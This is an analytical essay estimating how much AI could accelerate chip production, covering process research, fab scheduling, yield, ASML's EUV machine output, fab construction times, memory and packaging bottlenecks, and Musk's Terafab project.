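Even if AlphaChip beat human experts in every test, it would do little to shorten a chip project. The experts in these tests needed less than 12 hours for each design. A real chip has many blocks, and designers have to redo the placement after changes, so Google's claim that AlphaChip saves thousands of hours per TPU generation is plausible. But a team of 300 works about 1.2 million hours in two years, and several thousand hours is less than 1% of that.

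### Process research has to wait for wafers

Chip designers work within rules that the fab sets, such as how narrow a wire can be. Process engineers try to improve those rules with new transistor shapes, new materials or new recipes for etching. Computer models help them choose what to try. But models of the chemistry inside a machine are rarely accurate enough for a recipe to go straight to production, so the engineers make test wafers, measure them and adjust the recipe.

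Chip fabrication is harder for AI to improve than chip design. An agent can find out within minutes whether a circuit it wrote in Verilog works, but to test an etching recipe it has to wait for a machine to run it. Forethought adds that much of the expertise in fabrication passes from master to apprentice inside a few companies, so AI developers have little of it to train on.

Suppose a new process needs six rounds of test wafers. Each round spends three months in the fab, and engineers then take a month to analyse the results and plan the next round:

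6 × (3 + 1) = 24 months

If AI makes the analysis and planning instant, all six rounds still have to go through the fab, and the project takes 18 months. Better simulation could do more, because it might make some of the rounds unnecessary:

| Change | Rounds | Months per round | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Instant analysis | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Simulation replaces two rounds | 4 | 4 | 16 |
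| Both | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Both, and wafers move twice as fast | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |

Cutting two of the six rounds saves more time than making the analysis in every round instant. All the numbers here are invented, and the important one is how many rounds simulation can replace. There is little public evidence on that number because chipmakers keep this kind of research secret.

Process engineers already avoid full rounds where they can. To test one etching step, they can send wafers through only the steps around it, which may take days or weeks. They can also try different settings on different wafers in the same batch, and an AI that chose the settings well would learn more from each round. But some problems appear only on a complete chip, when one step damages something an earlier step made. Test wafers also take up machines that could be making chips for customers. A fab can move test wafers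 to the front of every queue, but then customers' wafers wait longer.

New machines and materials take even longer. ASML has to build and test a prototype before a chipmaker can begin its own rounds of test wafers. Forethought describes basic materials science as the extreme case, with sometimes very long delays, but argues that it contributes less to chip progress than design and ASML's research do.

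### What research has achieved so far

The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research this took. It divides the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971, while transistor counts were still growing at the same rate, about 35% a year with continuous compounding.

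These figures give a rough return on research. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times in the 43 years. Research effort rose about 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings.

21.5 / 4.2 = 5.1

Each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of the transistor count. Forethought gives the same ratio for computing power per dollar. The ratio depends on whose research is counted. In Bloom and colleagues' narrowest count of relevant research across the industry, effort rose only 8-fold, and the ratio is about 7. For Intel and AMD alone, effort rose 352-fold, and the ratio is 2.5.

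In the simplest model that fits these numbers, a ratio of five means that doubling research effort eventually makes chips 32 times as good, but those five doublings take decades. At first, progress is twice as fast, so nearly two doublings arrive in two years instead of one. It then slows because every advance makes the next one harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues stress that progress takes more and more research effort, but research can still yield very large gains as it gets harder. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on their paper, puts the total gain in chip density since 1970 at about 32 million-fold. It argues that nobody should be surprised that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first one did.

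It is less clear that AI could get the same return by adding only thought. Research spending also pays for machines, materials and test wafers, so the historical ratio reflects growth in thinking and these other inputs together. If thinking and experiments combine like the two inputs in the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the thinking alone raises effective research by only a third, which yields about two doublings of the transistor count instead of five. Without more experiments, even unlimited thinking would yield only five doublings in the long run. Forethought also expects a lower ratio for thinking alone, though it considers a ratio above one likely.

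### How much better chips can get

Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold in total if chips approach Landauer's limit. This limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further gains.

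A hundredfold improvement is 6.6 doublings, or 13 years at the pace of Moore's law. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, or 40 years. If each doubling of research effort still produced five doublings, as it did historically, the hundredfold improvement would need only about 2.4 times as much research effort. That estimate looks too low, because engineers could keep making transistors smaller between 1971 and 2014 and have much less room to do so now. The return will probably fall well before chips reach a physical limit.

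The millionfold figure is also an estimate of energy efficiency alone. How much computing a wafer can provide also depends on how many transistors fit in each chip's area and how quickly memory can supply data. Getting near Landauer's limit would almost certainly take new kinds of devices, and therefore new machines and rebuilt fabs. Even the hundredfold improvement would have to come partly from better manufacturing, and Forethought doesn't estimate how large that part is.

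## How much more can software get out of existing chip factories?

New processes take years to develop, but software can also raise the output of fabs that are already running. It can keep their machines busy for more of the day and help engineers raise the yield. A fab can install a new scheduling program within months, much sooner than anyone could build another fab.

### Why wafers wait

Wafers travel through a fab in lots, usually 25 wafers in a sealed carrier. Each lot returns to the same groups of machines for each layer of the chip, so lots that have just entered the fab compete for those machines with lots that are nearly finished. Some furnaces process several lots together, and the first to arrive has to wait for the others. Machines also need time to switch between products, and they often break down.

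*Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model fab in which the planned cycle time is 2.1 to 2.5 times the processing time, so lots would spend 52–60% of their time waiting or moving. The range is an assumption for setting due dates, so it is only a rough guide to real fabs. If it held for a wafer that spends four months in the fab, processing would take 1.6 to 1.9 months, and no scheduling program could get the cycle time below that.

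The earlier calculation multiplied throughput by cycle time to get the number of wafers in a fab. This relationship is Little's law, which holds for long-run averages. It also explains why a fab at its limit gains nothing by starting more wafers. The fab with 100,000 wafers inside can finish at most 25,000 a month. If its managers start 26,000 a month, it still finishes 25,000, and the queue grows by 1,000 wafers each month. After a year there are 112,000 wafers inside, and a new one needs 112,000/25,000 = 4.5 months to get through.

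A queue forms even at a machine with enough capacity, because lots arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait at a single machine:

wait ≈ u/(1 − u) × (ca² + cs²)/2 × t

Here u is the share of its available time that the machine is working, and t is the average time it needs for one lot. The middle term measures variability. ca is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its mean, and cs is the same ratio for processing times. For a machine that needs an hour per lot, the formula gives:

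| Machine use | u/(1 − u) | Wait if the variability term is 1 | Wait if it is 0.5 | Output compared with 90% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4 hours | 2 hours | −11% |
| 90% | 9 | 9 hours | 4.5 hours | 0 |
| 95% | 19 | 19 hours | 9.5 hours | +5.6% |
| 98% | 49 | 49 hours | 24.5 hours | +8.9% |

The wait more than doubles between 90% and 95% use, so fabs deliberately leave some machine time unused. If software halves the variability term, managers can stay at 90% use and cut the wait from 9 hours to 4.5, or go up to 95% and get 5.6% more output with about the same wait as before. Halving the term again would let them reach 97.5%, but that adds only another 2.6% to output.

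Real fabs have groups of similar machines, which can greatly shorten waits. If ten identical machines share one queue at 90% use, a standard extension of the formula gives a wait of about 40 minutes instead of nine hours, because each lot of wafers can go to whichever machine is free first. But many machines in a group can run only some of the recipes. Engineers can greatly shorten queues by testing more machines for more recipes, and software can help them choose which tests are worth the machine time.

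### How much better scheduling adds

Many fabs use simple rules to choose which lot a free machine processes next, such as taking whichever lot arrived first. Computing an exact plan for the whole fab is usually impractical. Stöckermann and colleagues point out that even a few hours would be too long to find a good plan, because breakdowns and delays would make it obsolete within minutes. An AI agent can instead learn in a simulation how to choose lots well, then make each choice as it comes up.

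Good scheduling can raise output as well as shorten queues. It reduces idle machine time by keeping the slowest machines supplied, filling the furnaces and grouping lots that need the same setup. The two recent studies from chipmakers give very different estimates of how much output this adds.

*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, a preprint from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics and the Politecnico di Milano, reports larger gains. It tests agents in a simulator built on data from a real fab. The agents trained on recorded decisions from 21 situations and then had to handle 10 new ones. The best agent achieved 18% more throughput than a first-come, first-served rule.

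However, a rule that simply picks the lot with the shortest processing time achieved 13.9% more. The best agent therefore produced only about 3.6% more than this rule, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. The similarity isn't surprising, because the training rewarded the agents for choosing lots with short processing times.

Stöckermann and colleagues, several of whom work for the German chipmaker Infineon, simulated a real fab with more than a thousand machines. Their agent improved throughput by up to 1% and reduced lateness by up to 4% compared with rules that experts had tuned separately for different groups of machines. Those rules are much harder to beat than first come, first served. In the five-machine model fab and in a larger public model, the same method improved throughput by several percent and reduced lateness by more than 10%.

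This gap may be partly because large fabs are harder to learn in. A common training method, which adjusts the agent many times during each simulated run, worked only in the five-machine model. In a real fab, one choice may affect deliveries weeks later, after thousands of other choices have affected them too. The researchers got better results with a method that tests many slightly different agents, scores each on the result of a whole run and builds the next set from the best ones. Agents that controlled more of the machines also had more room for improvement, so the 1% may not be the limit.

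Even the ranking of simple scheduling rules depends on which fab is simulated. In the larger public model, the fab finished 21% fewer wafers under the shortest-processing-time rule than under first come, first served. STMicroelectronics' 18% therefore can't be assumed to hold for other fabs, least of all TSMC's. Infineon and STMicroelectronics make many different products, while a fab for AI processors makes larger volumes of fewer products, so it is easier to schedule well without AI.

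The better estimate is that AI scheduling can soon add about 1% to the output of a fab that already has good scheduling rules. That gain is still worthwhile. On lines that process 180,000 wafers a month, it would add 1,800 wafers a month, or about 80,000 working chips the size of an H100 at a 75% yield.

### Keeping the machines running

**Predictive maintenance** uses sensor readings to estimate when a part will fail, so that technicians can replace it at a convenient time. Suppose a machine is out of service 10% of the time and has to work 81% of the time to keep up with demand. It is then busy for 81/90 = 90% of its available time. If better maintenance cuts the time out of service to 7%, that share falls to 87% and Kingman's factor falls from 9 to 6.75, so the average wait for each lot falls by a quarter. If this machine limits the whole fab's output, the fab can instead produce 3.3%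 more. The real benefit may be larger, because a few long breakdowns disrupt production more than many short planned stops do.

**Fault detection** compares each machine's temperatures, pressures and gas flows with their normal pattern and stops the machine if they differ too much. An etching machine that processes 100 wafers an hour could damage 800 in an eight-hour shift if nobody noticed a leaking valve. Software that detected the leak within six minutes would limit the damage to ten wafers. The threshold has to be set carefully, though, because every false alarm stops a machine that was working properly.

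**Virtual metrology** predicts a measurement, such as the thickness of a film, from the readings of the machine that made the film. Fabs measure only some of their wafers because measuring takes time. Predictions for every wafer let the control software adjust the process sooner for the next one, and let some lots skip the measuring station. But the model may become inaccurate after a technician replaces a part, so the fab still needs real measurements to check it.

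Lithography machines can make especially fine corrections because they print each chip on a wafer separately. ASML sells software that measures printed wafers and adjusts the settings automatically, including chip by chip. It also has a partnership with the French AI company Mistral. I-Connect007 reported in 2025 that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the partnership would let ASML build AI into all its products to improve productivity and customers' yields. Fouquet was describing a plan and gave no measured result.

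A **digital twin** is a simulation that the fab keeps up to date with data from its real machines. Engineers can use it to test a new scheduling rule or maintenance plan without risking customers' wafers.

Chipmakers rarely publish comparisons of the same fab with and without these methods, so it is hard to say how much each one adds in practice. The 3–5% higher equipment throughput that Wang cites for selected uses is plausible by the arithmetic above. But a vendor can truthfully report a 5% gain for one machine even if the fab's total output didn't rise because another machine was the bottleneck.

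### Raising the yield

If the yield rises from 70% to 90%, a fab gets 29% more working chips from the same wafers. No scheduling improvement in these studies comes close to that when compared with a well-tuned baseline. Yield can't exceed 100%, so a fab that starts at 70% can gain at most 43%, and one that starts at 90% can gain at most 11%.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall randomly on the wafer and that any one of them ruins a chip:

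yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. For a chip of 814 square millimetres like the H100's, a yield of 70% means about 0.044 defects per square centimetre. Getting to 90% means removing 70% of those defects. Each time the fab halves its defects, the yield rises to its own square root:

70% → 84% → 91% → 96% → 98%

The first halving of the defect density adds 20% more working chips, and the fourth adds only 2%, although each may take just as much work. Large chips benefit most, since a chip of one square centimetre would have a 96% yield at the same defect density. The model overstates the gain for an accelerator like the H100, because Nvidia switches on only 132 of the 144 main processing blocks on each chip and can therefore sell many chips that have a few faulty blocks.

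To find the cause of defects, engineers look at where the failed chips lie on the wafer and which machines the wafer passed through. Failures in a ring around the edge may come from uneven etching, while a line of them may be a scratch from a wafer handler. AI can search for such patterns across thousands of wafers and hundreds of steps, including combinations of steps that a person wouldn't think to check. If wafers fail only when they pass through one particular etching machine and then one particular cleaning machine, engineers may not find the problem by checking each machine separately. They still have to test the suspected cause on new wafers.

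AI could help most while a process is new. Suppose yield rises steadily from 50% to 90% over the first two years, averaging 70%. If better analysis lets the fab reach 90% after one year, the two-year average is 80%, and the fab produces 14% more working chips in that time. The advantage ends after two years, when yield would have reached 90% anyway. The next process will probably start with a low yield again, so chipmakers can benefit from faster learning once per generation.

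Most of the other gains come only once. A fab that goes from 90% to 95% machine use and from 70% to 90% yield produces 36% more working chips, equal to a little over two years of the growth SEMI expects in advanced capacity. Further improvements in use and yield could add at most another 17%, and the fab can't get all of that because queues grow without limit as machine use approaches 100%. An industry trying to double its output every year would use up both improvements within months.

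### Faster machines in the same buildings

Machine speed has no ceiling of this kind. ASML's main EUV machine, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, the NXE:3600D, according to ASML's annual report for 2025. The first NXE:3800Es could process just over 195 an hour at a standard dose of light, according to SemiWiki. ASML has since upgraded machines in customers' fabs to 220. These are ASML's own figures, and a chipmaker that needs more light for each wafer will get fewer wafers per hour.

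Upgrading an EUV machine from 195 to 220 wafers an hour can raise the output of a machine the chipmaker already owns by up to 13%. If each wafer needs 20 EUV layers and the machine prints 80% of the time, the upgrade raises its capacity from about 5,600 complete wafers a month to about 6,300.

Software accounts for only part of the 37% gain over the older model. The gain came from a stronger light source, a new wafer handler, faster stages (the tables that carry the wafers) and better imaging control. The light source has a stronger laser, a better droplet generator and better control of the plasma. Fast hardware is useless without software that keeps the wafer and the mask aligned, but ASML's figures don't separate the contributions of hardware and software.

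ASML's next big improvement also depends mostly on hardware. In current machines, a laser fires twice at each of 50,000 tin droplets a second, first to flatten the droplet and then to heat it into a plasma that emits EUV light. ASML has tested a source with twice as many droplets and three pulses per droplet, which raises the power from 600 to 1,000 watts, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. Teun van Gogh, who heads ASML's NXE machines, said each machine could process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030 (Evertiq, 2026). That is 50% more than now, or about 8% a year over five years. Output rises by less than the two-thirds increase in power, probably because the machine also needs time to move and align each wafer.

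It's not clear whether existing machines will benefit, because ASML couldn't confirm to heise online that it could upgrade them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech, plans to increase speed* lists a new laser system, debris collector, optics and stages among the parts the faster machines will need. Other suppliers must also develop new light-sensitive coatings and pellicles, the thin films that protect the masks. TrendForce suggests that ASML will concentrate on the NXE:3800E and newer models because older ones have trouble with heat. Development could continue after 2030, since *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a long-run projection of 400–500 wafers an hour.

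Chipmakers are paying for upgrades. ASML's sales of services and upgrades rose by 26% in 2025 to €8.2 billion, partly because of upgrades to NXE machines, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. In the second quarter of 2026, these sales were almost €300 million above the company's forecast, mainly because of additional upgrades, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of ASML's call with investors. They rose again in the third quarter, by 19%, according to Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. These totals include ordinary maintenance, so we can't tell from them how many extra wafers the upgrades produced. But upgrades matter enough for ASML to include them in its plan for dealing with its order backlog, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

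A faster EUV machine raises a fab's output only until another group of machines becomes the bottleneck. Beyond that point, extra speed can still let the chipmaker order fewer EUV machines for its next fab. Eight machines at 220 wafers an hour process as many wafers as eleven at 160.

### What automated fabs leave for AI

Leading fabs already need few people to handle wafers. Overhead vehicles carry batches of wafers between machines, software chooses where each batch goes next, and the machines load the right recipe and process the wafers automatically. The remaining staff are mostly technicians, who install, service and repair machines, and engineers, who work out why results have changed and what to do about it.

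At first, AI could take over more of the engineers' work than of the technicians'. Suppose a technician spends two hours finding a fault, three waiting for a part and three replacing it. An AI that diagnosed the fault instantly would shorten the repair from eight hours to six. If it also predicted the failure early enough for the part to be ready, the repair would take three hours. Shortening it further would require better tools, a machine that is easier to open, or a robot dexterous enough to work among delicate and sometimes toxic parts.

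Older fabs, where workers may still carry batches of wafers from one machine to the next, have more left to automate than TSMC's newest, so they have more to gain. They make many of the power chips that every AI server needs, though not the most advanced AI processors.

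## How fast can new chip factories and their machines be built?

Once a fab wastes little machine time and most of its chips work, a chipmaker that wants many more chips needs another fab. Building one takes about two years even in the countries that do it fastest. The machines inside it come from other factories, which are also hard to expand.

### From permit to full production

A chipmaker first chooses a site, designs the building and gets permits. Builders then lay the foundations, put up the shell and fit out the clean room, the hall where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Technicians move in the machines and connect them to power, gases and water. During qualification, engineers run test wafers until each machine, and then the whole process, gives the right results. In the ramp-up, the factory starts more and more wafers until it reaches its planned output. These stages can overlap,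 and a company can order machines before it has a site.

Published averages cover different parts of this sequence. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a CSET policy brief, examines about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started. Averages from the fab builder Exyte also include permitting and design. Exyte gives its average for Taiwan in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, and Semiconductor Digest reports Exyte's averages for Europe and the United States.

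| Source | Place and period | From | To | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | Taiwan | Permitting and design | Handover | 19 months |
| Semiconductor Digest | Europe | Permitting and design | Ready to start wafers | 34 months |
| Semiconductor Digest | United States | Permitting and design | Ready to start wafers | 38 months |
| VerWey | World, 1990–2020 | Start of construction | Production | 682 days (22 months) |
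| VerWey | Taiwan, 2010–2020 | Start of construction | Production | 642 days (21 months) |
| VerWey | United States, 2010–2020 | Start of construction | Production | 918 days (30 months) |

Handover may come before the machines are ready, so Taiwan's 19 months and America's 38 aren't strictly comparable. Exyte's figure for Taiwan includes permitting and design but is still lower than VerWey's, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the time spent on permits.

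None of the averages includes the whole ramp-up. Even SK hynix, which has decades of experience, expects this to take about ten months at M15X, a new memory fab. It planned to start the first wafers there in February 2026, according to PC Gamer's *'We have to support memory consumption for AI infrastructure'* (2026), and expects to reach maximum capacity by the end of the year, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*.

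### Why American fabs take longer

Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte also mentioned a very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months to build. An American company owned it, so the difference seems to come from the location rather than the company.

Permits are one cause of delay. *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a report that found Clean Air Act permits to be the main obstacle. Federal subsidies could also trigger a separate environmental review, though Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from it in 2024. In 2025, environmental reviews and residents' protests were still holding up Micron's memory fab in New York, SK hynix's HBM plant in Indiana and a packaging plant in Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'*. Singapore, by contrast, offers chipmakers plots that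 already have power and roads, and Taiwan's government gives new fabs a lot of logistical help, according to American Affairs.

VerWey also blames permitting, but his data suggest that it is only part of the problem. He measures from the start of construction, and American fabs of the 2010s still took nine months longer than Taiwanese ones. Waiting for permission to break ground can't explain that gap, though later permits, such as those for hazardous chemicals, may explain some of it.

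Lack of practice probably explains more of the US slowdown. Companies built 55 new fabs in the United States in the 1990s and 22 in the 2010s, while average construction time rose by 38%. In China, the number of new fabs rose from 75 in the 2000s to 95 in the 2010s, and the average time fell from 747 days to 675. Fabs also became more complex, but Taiwan, which builds some of the most advanced ones, took only 5% longer on average in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

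If American projects could match the 20-month Taiwanese one, they would take a little over half as long as they do now. Most of that saving would come from faster approvals, experienced crews and nearby suppliers. The remaining time looks much harder to cut. Japan's average, the fastest of any region in VerWey's data, was still 584 days, or 19 months. Size seems to matter little, perhaps because a larger site has room for more crews. For fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, the regional averages ranged from 655 to 731 days.

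TSMC's latest plan is at least as fast. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with mass production due in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026). That is roughly 15 to 20 months after the announcement, although TSMC may have prepared the site beforehand.

### What AI could shorten

Blaschitz proposes testing a digital copy of a fab before building the real one, which he calls "virtual commissioning". Engineers might then discover that a cooling system is too small while they can still fix it by changing a drawing. Exyte says this method revealed energy savings worth millions of dollars a year at a German fab. Engineers can also use it to simulate different construction schedules, but Exyte doesn't say how much time this saves.

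McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* describes a fab project in which a package of management tools, including a shared digital platform that showed progress and risks, shortened the schedule by eight weeks. If the project would otherwise have taken 38 months, that is a reduction of about 5%. McKinsey also recommends "generative scheduling", in which software compares many possible sequences of tasks and updates the plan when something changes.

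The table below roughly estimates what AI could do without robots. The first column of figures comes from SemiAnalysis's forecasts for Terafab, Elon Musk's planned fab in Texas, except for the eight months for permits and design, which is a guess. All the figures in the second column are guesses.

| Stage | Months now | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 8 | 4 |
| Shell and clean room | 20 | 18 |
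| Machine installation and qualification | 17 | 14 |
| Ramp-up | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 51 | 41 |

AI should help most with permits and design. It could draft a permit application and model a fab's emissions in days, and officials could use it to check the results. But residents would still need time to object, and a court could stop the project.

Construction depends on workers and deliveries of materials. McKinsey reports that electrical, cooling and plumbing systems often came late even when builders had ordered them well in advance. Software can help builders work around a missing transformer, but they still need the transformer. A company can save more time by having parts of the clean room made elsewhere while crews are still laying the foundations. AI could make this easier to organise, which McKinsey warns is hard.

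AI could plan the pipes and cables for each machine and work out why a test wafer failed. Engineers still have to run the test wafers, and a wafer takes months to go through the whole process. Increasing production depends on those same test results and on when the remaining machines arrive.

The total falls by a fifth, or ten months. An American project could save more than that by matching the construction time of the fast Taiwanese fab, and AI might help by guiding inexperienced crews. Without robots, this is probably the largest benefit AI could have for fab construction, but nobody has yet shown it on a real fab.

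### How quickly ASML can make more machines

A finished clean room can't produce advanced chips without EUV machines. Most of these are low-NA (numerical aperture) models, which can't print patterns as fine as the newer high-NA models can. ASML (2026) put its low-NA capacity at around 65 machines for 2026. In July it planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. It had the same plan for its immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print coarser layers. It can make about 130 of those in 2026.

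At 30% a year, the number of machines ASML makes annually doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 2.6 years

In October, ASML's chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that even two increases of 30% wouldn't be enough to meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans* (2026). ASML is now considering building perhaps a dozen more machines for 2028, Khaleej Times reports. With those machines, its output would grow by about 37% a year and double in 2.2 years.

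The number of machines that chipmakers own grows more slowly than ASML's yearly output. Suppose they had 300 low-NA machines at the start of 2026 (an invented round number) and never retire any:

| Year | New machines | Total at year end | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% |

Total printing capacity would grow somewhat faster than the number of machines, because new machines process more wafers per hour and chipmakers upgrade old ones. But to double the number of machines in one year, ASML would have had to make 300 in 2026, almost five times as many as it could make that year.

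Fouquet says that ASML's supply chain isn't the bottleneck, and neither is Zeiss, the German company ASML depends on for its extraordinarily precise optics. ASML hasn't said exactly what the bottleneck is, but its remedies suggest that it lacks room to assemble and test more machines at once. Jacob reports that ASML is trying to cut the time from the start of a machine's production in its clean rooms to shipment. The company has also started building a second campus, whose first phase should be complete in 2029.

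If space is the limit, a shorter cycle time raises output, unlike in the earlier example of a fab limited by its slowest machines. If ASML had 33 assembly bays and each machine occupied one for six months, it could make 66 machines a year. To make 30% more in the same bays, it would have to cut the time per machine to 4.6 months, and to 3.6 months for another 30%. Software that found assembly faults sooner could help, although ASML hasn't said publicly how much of the assembly time is spent finding faults.

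ASML's planned campus in the Netherlands faces some of the same obstacles as a fab. In May 2025, ASML expected the first staff to move in by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands*. An overloaded power grid, limits on nitrogen emissions and unsettled land purchases threatened that date.

ASML also has reasons not to expand as fast as it can. It could be left with unused factory space if the AI boom ends, so it now asks for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. In 2022 it planned capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025–2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*, but its capacity for 2026 is well below that. The shortfall may be due more to weak demand before the AI boom than to limits on what ASML could have built.

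If ASML tried to grow much faster, Zeiss might also become a bottleneck. Fouquet's statement is good evidence that the supply of optics can keep up with current plans, but doubling ASML's output every year would require its suppliers to do the same.

A shortage of EUV machines doesn't affect all chipmakers equally. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it didn't expect equipment to constrain its expansion. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027 was already booked by then. If ASML can't make more machines, a company that finishes its fab early may get chips sooner, but mostly by taking machines that another fab would have used.

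### Memory and packaging

More processors are of little use to an AI company without enough memory to go with them. SK hynix (2026), the largest maker of HBM, expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030. It says this is because the most advanced processes are difficult and new plants have long lead times. Its HBM and other working memory are effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Customers want more than twice as much as it can supply.

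SK hynix's managers also warned that building more fabs won't necessarily increase supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). HBM takes more wafer capacity per bit than ordinary memory, and each new process adds fewer bits per wafer than earlier ones.

One response is to use shorter stacks of memory chips. SK hynix can make 96 chips into eight stacks of 12 or 12 stacks of eight. Customers who accept the shorter stacks can build 50% more accelerators from the same number of memory chips, though each accelerator has a third less memory unless the individual chips hold more. SK hynix says some customers are doing this, and that denser chips will make up for much of the loss. Substitutions like this can happen within a year or two, while new fabs are still under construction.

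Samsung will take longer to add capacity at its new site. It was due to break ground on its first fab in Yongin, near Seoul, in late October 2026 and plans to open it in 2029. Part of the delay was Samsung's own choice, because it told investors in 2025 it would put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion. Micron has blamed the shortage on high demand, but also had to wait for permits in New York. Both companies have since been booking ASML machines.

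Advanced packaging is also in short supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that capacity for CoWoS, the technique that joins processors to HBM, was "extremely tight" (Flora Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October he said TSMC still couldn't keep up with demand, although it was adding a lot of capacity every year. A packaging shortage can delay accelerators whose processors are already finished, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

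Packaging should be easier to expand than chipmaking because it doesn't need EUV machines and more companies can do it. Outside packaging firms are adding capacity, and Intel is preparing to mass-produce EMIB-T, its competing technique, for customers' 2027 products. But a packaging plant still needs a site, a clean room and permission to build.

### Terafab as a test

Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are trying to build a fab faster than experienced chipmakers usually do in the United States. The fab, Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, is meant to make processors and memory and package them in one place. NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?* (2026) says the full plan covers about 100 million square feet and could cost $55–119 billion over up to four phases. The $16.8 billion first phase costs less than the $20 billion or more that Blaschitz gives for a single large fab.

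The early stages went quickly. SpaceX filed an application with the county in May 2026, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). A filing in June led to angry objections at a public hearing, partly over water and gas-fired power, but SpaceX announced the site in early August. Drone footage from mid-September showed crews digging foundations. The first phase was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése* (2026). Photographs in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) show structures rising on the site by the end of November.

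This suggests that an American project with strong support from the state can go from applying to the county to laying foundations in about four months. Musk's companies also ordered equipment in April, before announcing the site, so that planning could continue while they waited for delivery.

The later stages will be a harder test. Musk is aiming for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the schedule is very uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects Terafab to take 20 months to build, 17 to equip and 6 to ramp up, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026). On that schedule, the fab would start operating in late 2029 and reach volume production by mid-2030.

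SemiAnalysis's dates seem much more plausible than Musk's. Counting from October 2026, VerWey's 30-month average for American fabs would put the start of production in spring 2029, and ramp-up would come after that. Terafab also plans to use Intel's 14A process, which Intel hopes to bring into volume production in the second half of 2028. To meet Musk's date, a company that has never run a fab would have to reach volume production with 14A at the same time as Intel.

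The test chip, which Musk's companies plan to make at a smaller research fab near Austin, will give an earlier indication. Construction there began in April 2026. SemiAnalysis expects the building to take 15 months and equipping it another 6, so the fab would produce no wafers before early 2028. The first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027 and may have to be stored until the building is ready. Even if the building is ready by then, a chip due by June 2027 almost certainly can't depend on that machine.

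TSMC's experience might help, and Wei has discussed using some of Terafab's capacity. But he said TSMC would have to operate any such fab, while Musk insists his companies will run Terafab themselves.

### What money has sped up since 2024

Chipmakers now have more money than they can quickly turn into new capacity. In August 2026, SK hynix committed 54 trillion won, about $38 billion, to two more memory fabs, according to Engadget's *SK Hynix pledges $38 billion*. That is less than two-thirds of its operating profit for that quarter. The first clean room in either fab won't start production before June 2029, almost three years after the decision.

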